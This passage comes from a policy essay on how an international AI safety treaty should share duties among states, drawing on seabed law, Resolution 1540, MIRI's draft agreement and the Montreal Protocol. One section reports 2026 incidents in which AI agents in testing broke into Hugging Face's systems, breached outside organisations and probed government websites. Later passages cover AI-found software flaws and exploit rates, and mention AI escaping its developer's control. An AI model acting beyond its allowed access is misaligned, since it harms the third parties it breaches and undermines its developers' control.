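It added that equal treatment was consistent with the need to stop companies in developed states from setting up subsidiaries in developing ones in the hope of lighter regulation. It said the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest standards of environmental protection. Freestone compares this with flags of convenience for ships, which Barrett lists as vessel reflagging.

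The Chamber did accept that rules imposing direct obligations on sponsoring states could treat developed and developing states differently. One such obligation is the precautionary approach, which requires a state to act on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. Under the Rio Declaration, states apply it "according to their capabilities", so the Chamber accepted that the approach might demand more of developed states. The standard depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the particular state in the relevant field. The Chamber did not extend this allowance to the duty to follow best environmental practices. It also said that developing states should receive the assistance they need, including training.

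Nauru also got a partial answer to its worry about liability. A sponsoring state must take all necessary and appropriate measures to make its company comply, but it doesn't have to guarantee compliance. If it has taken those measures and the company still causes damage, the state isn't liable. But Freestone reports that a contract with the company is not enough, and that the state needs laws and administrative measures at least as stringent as the authority's own rules. A poor state may find it easier to accept the same duty as a rich one if it answers only for its own conduct.

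The opinion supports equal duties in AI less directly than the warning about states of convenience suggests. The Chamber inferred equality from the wording of a treaty and cited the danger of havens as a further reason for it. It didn't hold that international law forbids lighter duties, and in that passage it gave no example of a company that had already moved to a lenient sponsor. Nauru's account of its own position shows how this could happen, since Nauru lacked the means to mine and was sponsoring a company that hoped to.

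The case for equal duties is stronger for AI than for seabed mining in two respects. A seabed miner needs the International Seabed Authority's approval as well as a sponsoring state, so the sponsor is not the only check, whereas no comparable body has to approve an AI developer's work. The Chamber's allowance for differences in states' capacity would also be more dangerous in AI. An inexperienced regulator's failure to notice an unfamiliar environmental risk might damage only one part of the ocean, but failure to notice that an AI system was about to escape its developer's control could harm every state.

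### Resolution 1540

A state takes on the duties of a seabed sponsor only if it chooses to sponsor somebody, but it cannot opt out of Resolution 1540. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member. Investigators had recently exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which sold nuclear technology abroad and had parts for uranium centrifuges made in Malaysia, where export controls were weak.

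UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids every state to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, secure the relevant materials, and control its borders and exports. No state has a lighter duty because it is poor or has no weapons industry. The resolution recognises that some states may need help and invites others to provide it. It requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls, which gives states some choice in how they comply.

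This is probably the closest parallel to a universal safety duty for AI, but it doesn't treat states equally in every way. The recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the resolution did not alter anyone's rights under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A similar AI treaty could require every state to keep dangerous models away from criminals while leaving a few governments free to build them. It would help against misuse, but much less against a loss of control in a government's own project.

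States have been slow to carry out the resolution. More than 180 of the 193 UN members have now sent a first report to the committee that oversees it, though the Security Council had asked for these reports within six months. A report only describes what a state has done, and controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones. The committee can't punish a state that does little. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, when the resolution will be 28 years old. The Council can impose a legal duty on every state in a day, but states may need decades to carry it out. If the equipment needed to train a given model shrinks as quickly as Scher and colleagues fear, such a delay would leave many places where people could hide the training.

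### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft tries to set out equal duties for AI in detail. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Each party would promise not to develop such a system and to prevent anyone else from doing so on its territory. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues compare this with the NPT, which has 191 parties but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. They reject even a few such exceptions for AI because they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

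The main duties apply to every party:

- It has to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and report planned runs above 10²² before they start.
- Within 120 days it has to find all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move them into declared facilities, which inspectors can monitor.
- It must not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement unless the agreement's technical body authorises the sale.
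- It has to prevent prohibited research and give a domestic agency the power to penalise researchers who do it.
- If the agreement's governing council orders an inspection of a suspected site, it has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

None of the articles on training, chips, research or inspections sets a lighter standard for poorer or smaller states. In practice, a state without large groups of chips would have less to do, but the same rules would apply as soon as it acquired them.

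The differences between states lie in power, money and methods of inspection. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. They would also pay for the organisation's regular budget. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The Council could invite other parties into its discussions, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them as members.

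The draft also allows inspectors to use different methods at different facilities. At sensitive national-security sites, they might rely more on automated monitoring and have less physical access. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement more acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but might damage the agreement if states thought the arrangement unfair. States with large military data centres would presumably benefit most. So the most obvious risk from lighter inspection in this draft comes from a concession to powerful states, which are best able to exploit it.

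Even formal universal membership is difficult to achieve. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which many governments don't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement. An AI agreement may therefore need ways to bind places that cannot sign it.

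### Pressure on states that stay out

A common safety duty does not eliminate havens if states can avoid it by not joining. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade to encourage states to join. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or projects, if their regulation met agreed minimum standards. The proposal draws partly on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering.

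States that joined could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop exporting specialised chips to it. A developer that moved there to escape regulation would then have trouble buying equipment and would lose many customers.

Sanctions often fail because each state would like to keep trading while the others stop. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the import and export restrictions a condition of certification. A state that continued to trade with a haven would risk losing its own access to the certified market. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

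This would work best against a company that wants to sell its products, and would do little to deter a group that wants a weapon or somebody who already has a stolen model and enough chips to run it. Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer, so it wouldn't stop a government from developing a dangerous system for its armed forces. Customs officers would also have to find out whether a manufacturer had used uncertified AI to design a part or run a factory, which may not be apparent from the finished product. And a country with a big domestic market and its own chip industry would have much less to lose than a small state like Nauru.

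Scher and colleagues rely on similar pressure but would go further. In their draft, sales of AI chips would normally be approved between parties but not to outsiders. Outside states could still rent computing power from parties, under monitoring. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, parties could use other means to disrupt it. These terms would give a reluctant state a strong reason to join, but they would also make the supposedly common duty depend on powerful states' willingness to use coercion.

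### Duties that a state cannot perform

Equal legal duties may not produce equal protection. A law against reckless training has little effect if no official can recognise a training run. The chips in a data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million at 2025 prices, about nine times Nauru's annual output at the time of the seabed opinion. A government that small could hardly supervise such a project with its own staff. An unenforced duty could even make matters worse if other states assumed it was being enforced and stopped checking.

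This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty's text, but it doesn't support a lighter duty. If Nauru had no duty to supervise the data centre, the data centre would still be unsupervised, and the developer would also have legal permission. Nauru's inability to supervise the activity is a reason to prevent it there or have somebody else supervise it.

Preventing frontier AI development may be easier than supervising it. A small ministry that couldn't evaluate a frontier model might still be able to refuse permission for a large data centre. Scher and colleagues take this approach to hardware. Their draft would require factories to stop making AI chips if nobody could track them properly, and operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The standard of safety would be the same everywhere, but states without good regulators would lose more of the benefits of AI.

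Trager and colleagues offer another way to meet the duty. Their organisation could monitor companies directly for any state that wanted it to, so developing states could take part at low cost. It would also check whether states perform their duties. According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the organisation could refuse to certify a jurisdiction that has weak rules or fails to enforce its rules.

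Neither approach would help much where the government doesn't control its territory, or where the danger is a copied model that runs on a few chips. Outside help could also arrive too late. A treaty could partly address this delay by barring a state from hosting large AI projects until it passed an inspection. The state would have less to administer in the meantime, without giving developers the opening that a later deadline would.

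### States that had no say

Equal duties are harder to accept when other states have written them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that not all states currently have meaningful representation in AI governance, although everyone has a stake in it. Bremmer and Suleyman expect most countries to depend on a few rich states and companies for access to frontier AI. A government in that position may see a common safety rule as a way for the leading states and companies to protect their advantage. India and other states raised a similar complaint in the debate before the vote on Resolution 1540, when they questioned whether the fifteen-member Security Council should legislate for the whole world.

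If one state's refusal could ruin the result, states outside the agreement also have bargaining power. Trade pressure reduces that power and may leave a small economy with no realistic alternative to joining. But the treaty also depends on officials there reporting suspicious projects promptly and letting inspectors in, and a government that joined under threat has less reason to do either willingly. Trager and colleagues recognise that a small group may have to start the regime because agreement among all states could take too long. States that join later would then face rules they hadn't helped to write.

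A state can vote on the standard without being exempt from it. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and other states on their organisation's board, with safeguards against using the organisation for unrelated political ends. In the seabed case, Nauru, a small state, also took part in a decision about its own duties. It raised the issue, the authority's council agreed without objection to seek an opinion, and representatives of Nauru and Fiji spoke at the hearing. The Chamber then held developing states to the same duties as other states.

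Wider participation could make an AI agreement slower to adapt. Scher and colleagues keep their Executive Council small partly so that it can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Their draft also lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes for thirty days, after which the Council must approve them. Giving all parties a vote on permanent changes would preserve that emergency power, but the United States and China would have to give up some of the control that might persuade them to join.

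## The case for heavier duties on the states that host frontier developers

A government that had no part in writing a safety rule may object to it less if the rule puts the heaviest duties on the states that create the danger. On this view, each state's duties should depend on how dangerous the AI development on its territory is and how much the state can do to control it. The few states that host frontier developers would have to license large training projects, bring in outside experts to test the models, pay for damage abroad, and make companies guard the models against theft. Other states would have a few basic duties, such as reporting incidents and refusing to shelter a developer that another state had banned. They would take on further duties later, or only if a frontier developer set up there.

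Supporters of heavier duties on host states can accept that one careless developer anywhere could harm everyone. They can argue that nearly all the developers now able to do so work in a few countries, so a treaty should deal with those countries first.

### Where the danger arises

*The Differentiated Global South*, by Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how unevenly AI development is spread. The United States and China produce most frontier models. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A directory that the paper cites lists 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa.

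These figures are only rough guides to danger. Private investment figures leave out state money, and the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts Chinese state-backed support for AI-related firms at $210 billion over a decade. A count of data centres gives a small one the same weight as a huge training site. Still, any reasonable count would find few frontier developers in Malawi or Fiji.

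A few countries' products also reach almost everyone. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. A fault in one American model could therefore affect users in most countries, and their governments could do little to correct it. UNCTAD gives an example from ordinary software, a faulty update distributed by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 that crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. Better testing by the company might have prevented this, but a duty on the countries where the computers crashed would hardly have done so.

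The AI agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026 also came from leading developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the break-in. Anthropic, another leading American developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

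These incidents show that even wealthy companies with their own safety researchers do not always keep their agents within the limits they set. A treaty that concentrated on the other 190 or so states would not have addressed them. But none of the incidents was a catastrophe, and those that become public are a biased sample, because companies that monitor their agents and publish what they find appear in the record more often than others. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A victim with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the attack, and a more secretive developer might not have admitted responsibility. The incidents are therefore good evidence that leading developers can be dangerous, but they give little reason to think that other developers are safe, and they cannot be used to predict which countries will have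 dangerous systems in five years.

### Keeping responsibility clear

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could leave no one in particular responsible for it. People commonly treat safety as the responsibility of the leading companies and states, which gives those actors a clear moral reason to act. If every country has to help supply safety, that reason becomes weaker.

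Suppose a treaty requires all its parties to "promote safe AI" and a developer in one of them causes a serious accident. At the next conference, that state's delegates could point out that sixty other parties have not yet passed an AI law, and the conference might end with a call for all parties to do better. If the treaty had made host states responsible for supervising frontier developers, the delegates would have to explain what their own government had done.

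Blomquist and colleagues present this as a tension to manage and don't recommend exempting anyone. They want broad cooperation that keeps the leading states accountable, and they suggest that countries could develop safety rules at home before agreeing on international ones. Nuclear safety developed this way. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the United States improved its own regulation, and the lessons later contributed to international standards. The precedent is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, since regulators could learn from Three Mile Island only because the damage was limited.

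But equal duties don't have to blur responsibility. Every driver has the same duty not to drive drunk, and that doesn't make a drunk driver less guilty. Likewise, if every state has a precise duty to supervise any frontier developer on its territory, only the states with such developers can breach it. The delegates in the example could change the subject because their treaty was vague, and heavier duties in equally vague terms would let them do the same.

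The accountability argument is more convincing about who should pay. Safety research, inspections and compensation for victims all need funding, and equal shares would make some countries pay for a danger they did little to create. Blomquist and colleagues report a similar criticism of climate agreements, that they can enforce "uniform responsibility for an unequally-created problem".

### What equal duties would cost the others

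Strict rules for states with no frontier developer may also achieve little. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures and assumes that risks add up across states, precautions in the two frontier states reduced the world's risk by 7.6 percentage points, about eight times as much as halving the risk in all 190 others.

The 190 governments would also need staff. If a country has no planned frontier training and only a handful of officials who understand AI, those who prepare to inspect such training can't also check the software that allocates hospital beds and welfare payments. Small firms would face a similar trade-off. UNCTAD notes that large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while small ones may have to take the money from innovation. A demanding rule could therefore protect leading companies from competitors in poorer countries.

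Developing countries raised the same worry in the climate negotiations, fearing that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. Blomquist and colleagues trace CBDR in the climate convention to that fear and expect the fear to return with AI. They argue that a developing country can't rely on the promise, made by some people, that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that the distribution of costs hardly matters. Without a say now, they argue, the country could miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

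How much a country loses depends on what the rule covers. A small software company in Kenya would have to pay for a licence if a treaty required one for every AI product, but it wouldn't have to do anything if the treaty prohibited only the training of frontier models without outside testing. So concern about economic development is a good reason to keep a common duty narrow, but a much weaker reason to exempt a country from a narrow duty aimed at preventing catastrophe.

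### Who has proposed different duties for AI

Most developing countries have had little influence on AI rules. UNCTAD examined seven major international initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none of them. Since 2025, organisations and scholars from these countries have often called for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in AI, but not all of them mean lighter safety duties by it.

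In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, the Pakistani lawyers Ullah and Sohail (2025) come closest to proposing a tiered treaty. They want each state's commitments to depend on its capacity, its regulation and the risks it faces, as under the Paris Agreement, so that developed and developing countries don't "carry the same load". General duties would apply to every state, and annexes would add rules for sensitive areas such as autonomous weapons and biometric surveillance. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to assess risks before release and submit to audits afterwards. A Global AI Observatory would review compliance each year.

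Ullah and Sohail also want the treaty to stop companies from moving to countries with weaker safeguards. Tiers could undermine this goal, because such a company would look for a state in a lower tier. The general duties in their proposal could solve the problem if they included supervising dangerous development, but Ullah and Sohail don't specify which duties are general and which depend on capacity.

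The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, uses stronger language, but about AI's environmental impact. Its *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee Study* (2026) calls for CBDR to be "the backbone of AI governance". It proposes holding developed countries and large technology companies to a higher standard, because they create most of the demand for energy-intensive models, and having them finance better cooling systems for data centres in developing countries.

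Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries also invoked CBDR in a joint statement before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to Lean, they wanted it to guide international cooperation, especially support for locally led AI infrastructure. In the same statement, they called for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, including spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They evidently saw no conflict between unequal burdens and a moratorium that applies to everyone.

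In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning that countries' rules should work together but leave each country free to address local conditions. This principle could justify different rules on language, data or public services, but it would be much less suited to controlling a system that could cause harm everywhere. The South Centre also wanted developing countries to help write safety standards, which suggests that it still expected such standards to be needed.

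Chinese proposals also vary. Cai and Guan recommend phased governance for countries with little capacity, but they reject treating developing countries as a single group. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the means to pursue their own AI policies, while many small island states rely on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A slow timetable that suits Fiji might be dangerous in a country that is building large data centres. The 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (*Global AI Governance Initiative*), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible about military AI, but it sets no specific duty for those powers. China (2025) submitted the initiative again to a UN commission on science and technology.

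China's position also shows a weakness in copying CBDR from the climate treaties, which divided the world into developed and developing countries. The climate convention classes China as a developing country, yet China is one of the two leading AI powers. A treaty with the same division would give China lighter duties than Iceland. For duties to follow danger, a treaty would have to classify states by the AI development they host, which most calls for CBDR in AI do not propose.

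### Due diligence already depends on capacity

A duty of due diligence requires a state to make a proper effort to prevent harm. Capable states must already do more to meet this duty, even though its wording is the same for every state. Two international courts have recently applied this idea to climate change.

In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion requested by a group of small island states. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024) explains that the law of the sea convention never mentions CBDR but requires states to fight marine pollution with "the best practicable means at their disposal" and "in accordance with their capabilities". The tribunal held that this wording contains some elements of the principle, and it found the same idea behind the convention's duty to assist developing states. It also warned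 that states must not use limited means as an excuse for undue delay or inaction.

The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion likewise demands more of states with greater means. But as Rajamani points out, the court did not say whether a state that has contributed more to the harm must also meet a higher standard of diligence. The two opinions support duties based on capacity more clearly than duties based on blame, though they concern the environment and can't settle the law on AI.

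International judges also expect more care from a state where an activity is riskier, as the seabed chamber held in 2011. A government that hosts a frontier developer would therefore have to do more than one whose companies only make software for shops. In a rich host state, risk and capacity both support a high standard. If a poor state hosted a frontier developer, the risk would raise the standard while the state's lack of means lowered it, and neither climate opinion explains how to weigh the two when one failure could be catastrophic. A treaty could avoid this uncertainty by fixing some measures in advance, for example by forbidding any state to license a frontier project without an independent safety test. Capacity would then affect only what a state had to do beyond those measures.

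Due diligence also has a practical drawback, because courts usually rule on a state's conduct only once the damage has occurred. A judgment against the host state after an oil spill could deter other states, but one after a global catastrophe would be of little use.

Shipping law takes a stricter approach. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts common but differentiated responsibilities with the International Maritime Organization's principle of "no more favourable treatment", under which less developed states do not get easier rules. This is presumably because shipowners can reflag their ships, whereas power stations cannot be moved. Large AI training centres are also hard to move, but trained models can easily be moved between countries, so there is more room for states to have different duties on building and supervising data centres than on protecting copied models.

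### Ten years' grace under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that succeeded despite lighter duties for some states. Its parties agreed in 1987 to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs, provided it stayed below that ceiling in the meantime.

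The parties later tightened the timetable. Developed countries had to end nearly all their consumption of CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999 and end it by 2010. Because developed countries had brought their own deadline forward, the gap for CFCs grew from ten years to fourteen.

The ceiling alone could not have protected the ozone layer if developing countries had industrialised quickly using CFCs. Nearly four billion people lived in these countries in 1987. If each had used the full 0.3 kilograms, the total would have been over a million tonnes, about as much as the whole world was consuming at the time.

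Trade restrictions and money made that less likely. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from states outside the treaty, later stop exporting CFCs to them, and restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. China and India still stayed out until the parties decided in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. If a developing country couldn't comply because it had received too little help, it could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not begin non-compliance proceedings until they had considered its case.

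The delay was tolerable because protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate effort. A tonne of a given CFC did the same small damage wherever people released it, so faster cuts in rich countries could make up for slower ones in poor countries. Even a serious violation after the grace period ended probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC, and the following year researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

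Part of this reasoning applies to AI. If separate risks add up, extra safety in the United States can offset a small extra risk in a state with a later deadline. But CFCs did their damage gradually, which gave governments time to notice and respond, while a single AI system might cause an irreversible disaster before anyone had measured a trend. A ten-year grace period is also very long for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, as in the estimate that MIRI's draft treaty cites, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over those ten years.

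A ceiling per person would fail as well. Suppose a state with a later deadline could use 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per inhabitant each year for training. India, with about 1.4 billion people, could train a system with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, fourteen times the limit in MIRI's draft, while Nauru would be allowed only about 10²⁰. A country's large population does not make an unsafe system built there less dangerous, so the ceiling would have to apply to each project.

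The Montreal Protocol let developing countries keep using harmful products for some years if they stayed below a ceiling, but a state with a grace period under an AI treaty could not safely host even one reckless frontier project. It would have to keep such projects out from the first day. The treaty could postpone only its other duties, such as setting up a full regulator or testing less dangerous systems.

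### Limits on differential treatment

Legal scholars have proposed limits on how far treaties should treat states differently. Those who have examined the question include Lavanya Rajamani, in work that predates her article on the climate opinion, and Christopher Stone, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* (2004). The two limits that matter most here are that differential treatment must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and that it must end when the difference that justified it ends.

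An AI treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe could exempt a poor state from paying for safety research without defeating its purpose, provided that others paid. It could also let that state send shorter reports or contribute less to the inspectors' budget. But it would defeat its purpose if it let the state ignore a developer that was training a dangerous system. Exemptions therefore have to be judged separately for each duty, because a general grant of "lighter duties" could include dangerous exemptions along with harmless ones.

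Concessions in climate policy have proved hard to end on time. The 1992 climate convention listed developed countries in an annex and treated the rest as developing. China still had no emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol when it became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006. The Paris Agreement has no such lists, so governments in effect decide for themselves whether they count as developed or developing.

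The International Court of Justice described a spectrum of states from the least developed to the developed, with many in between that have progressed since 1992. Rajamani reports that Judge Xue counted 110 states in the middle group and objected that the court gave no "specific and credible criteria" for it. Rajamani replies that the climate treaties never had such criteria for the other categories either.

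An AI treaty could base heavier duties on whether a state hosts a frontier developer, which is easier to establish than whether it is a developing country. The Montreal Protocol's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person had the same advantage, because officials could compare a country's consumption with a number instead of debating its place in the world economy. States would still argue about where to set the threshold for AI, but they could do so before anyone knew which country would cross it next.

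### When a state gains a frontier developer

A state's lighter duties can end as soon as a frontier developer arrives, which is the best reply to the objection that reckless developers will move wherever duties are lighter. If a company moved its frontier project from California to Nauru, Nauru would become a host state and owe everything the United States had owed, so the company would gain no legal advantage by moving.

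This works only if the government can perform its new duties when they begin. A treaty can raise Nauru's duties overnight, but hiring and training inspectors takes time. The reply therefore depends on the safeguard suggested earlier, that no state with a weak regulator may host a large project until the state has passed an inspection.

Heavier duties for host states also depend on identifying which states are hosts. A government with no duty to keep track of large data centres may not know what the chips in them are doing, and one that does know may prefer not to report a profitable new industry. Every state would therefore have to keep a register of large computing facilities and give inspectors access to them, and an outside body would have to decide when the heavier duties apply. If states could classify themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement, some would probably deny being hosts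 to avoid those duties.

Home-state rules that follow a company abroad could close part of the remaining gap. If they stopped four out of five relocations by reckless developers, the expected increase in the world's risk in the earlier example would fall from 4.8 percentage points to about 1. However, these rules would not stop a new developer that had never worked in a host state.

Heavier duties can also make the problem worse, because the wider the gap between the duties of host states and those of other states, the more a developer saves by moving elsewhere. Host states could carry some burdens without giving companies this incentive. For example, if the American government paid for international inspections out of general taxation, an American developer would not save anything by leaving.

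Heavier duties would also need the agreement of the states that would bear them. Rajamani recounts that during the negotiation of the climate convention, the United States proposed amendments to keep common but differentiated responsibilities from becoming a binding principle or spreading into general international law. With AI, the United States would have another reason for caution, as could China, because heavier duties could slow its developers while a rival's continued. Each would probably accept such duties only if the other did too and both could verify compliance.

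## The case for relying on a few capable states

If the United States and China could each confirm that the other was taking proper precautions, the remaining 190 or so states might seem to have little to do. Asteroid defence needs one country with suitable rockets, and requiring states with no space programme to build them too would make nobody safer. If AI safety also needs only a few capable states, universal duties are unnecessary.

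People who hold this view often treat three claims as one. The first is that everyone can use a safety method once somebody has found it. The second is that strong defences can stop a reckless actor's attack from becoming a catastrophe. The third is that a few powers can restrain one another and police everybody else. Any of these could be true without the others, and each implies different obligations for other states.

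### A safety method that everyone can use

Safety research comes closest to asteroid defence, so a treaty need not make Brazil repeat what a laboratory in Canada has already found and published. But a safety method protects nobody until developers use it. Suppose two frontier states each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new method cuts this to 1 per cent wherever developers apply it. The combined risk falls from 9.75 per cent to about 2 per cent if developers in both states adopt the method, but only to about 6 per cent if developers in just one state do. Companies would adopt it willingly if it also improved their products. But if it slowed training or made systems less useful, the most reckless developers would probably be the last to use it, and safety would again depend on the weakest link.

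A better alignment method can even increase the danger. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. They warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system but lose its entire value of $100 billion in a catastrophe that cost the world $10 trillion. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the company expects to lose $20 billion, so it doesn't release the system. If a new method cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the company's expected loss falls to $5 billion and it releases the system, which exposes the world to an expected loss of $500 billion.

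Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block a release that is worthwhile only for the developer. They also note that some alignment findings help developers build more capable systems, and suggest considering whether to share those findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. A state that followed this advice would keep part of its safety research from the developers who most needed it. Still, Guest and colleagues think governments can manage these problems well enough for alignment research to be very beneficial overall.

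If one country can supply the research, other states don't need a duty to do any themselves. They still need a duty to make dangerous developers on their territory apply the results, and the legal power to stop a release.

### Defences against a reckless actor

Even a developer that ignored every safety method might do little damage if its system could attack only well-protected targets. In the earlier example with 192 states, a reckless developer's move to an exempt state raised the world's risk from 3.8 to 8.6 per cent. If defences everywhere stopped nine out of ten catastrophes, the same move would raise the risk from about 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. The move would still more than double the risk, but it would add only a tenth as much, so the exemption would be easier to tolerate.

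This assumes that the attacker gets only one chance. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Defences that fail only occasionally may therefore be good enough against accidents but not against a persistent attacker.

Two American developers put the idea into practice in cybersecurity in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because criminals could use it to exploit software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the people who maintain important software repair it before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla, which makes the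 Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly reserves its most capable cyber models for approved defenders. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, Mozilla patched a flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that the patch closed the route these entrants planned to use, although they may have withdrawn for other reasons. This comes closer than a count of flaws to showing that an attack was prevented.

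Flaws have been found much faster than they have been patched. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that this figure came from only 33 organisations, and that over 9,300 patches had come out by October, which is roughly one for every 14 flaws.

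The difference is largest for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported a total of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. Anthropic said business customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster mainly because they were repairing their own code.

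These figures warrant caution. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting repairs, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Not every finding is a real danger, either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the first 23,019 candidates and confirmed about nine in ten of those, but the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Mythos had rated eight flaws in a small published group as critical, and only one kept that rating after independent review. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for releasing too little detail for outsiders to judge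 its results.

As with safety methods, one company can search the world's software for flaws, but thousands of maintainers have to repair it, and their users have to install the repairs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why this takes so long for power grids and water systems. Operators often can't interrupt the service to update it, some equipment works only with old software, and some suppliers have gone out of business. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

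The same models also make attacks easier. In a test that Help Net Security describes, Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's code and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 trials, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two. The test was easier than a real attack, because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections and the models didn't have to find the flaws themselves. But a defender's advantage depends on getting the better model before attackers do. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

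Good cyber defences would reduce other states' duties without removing them. A state with no AI industry would still have to keep the computer systems in its hospitals and power stations up to date, with help if necessary. A state with a capable developer would have to prevent the release of an equally dangerous model while defenders elsewhere were still making repairs, because one release could end the head start that defenders in every country have over attackers.

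### Biological attacks and loss of control

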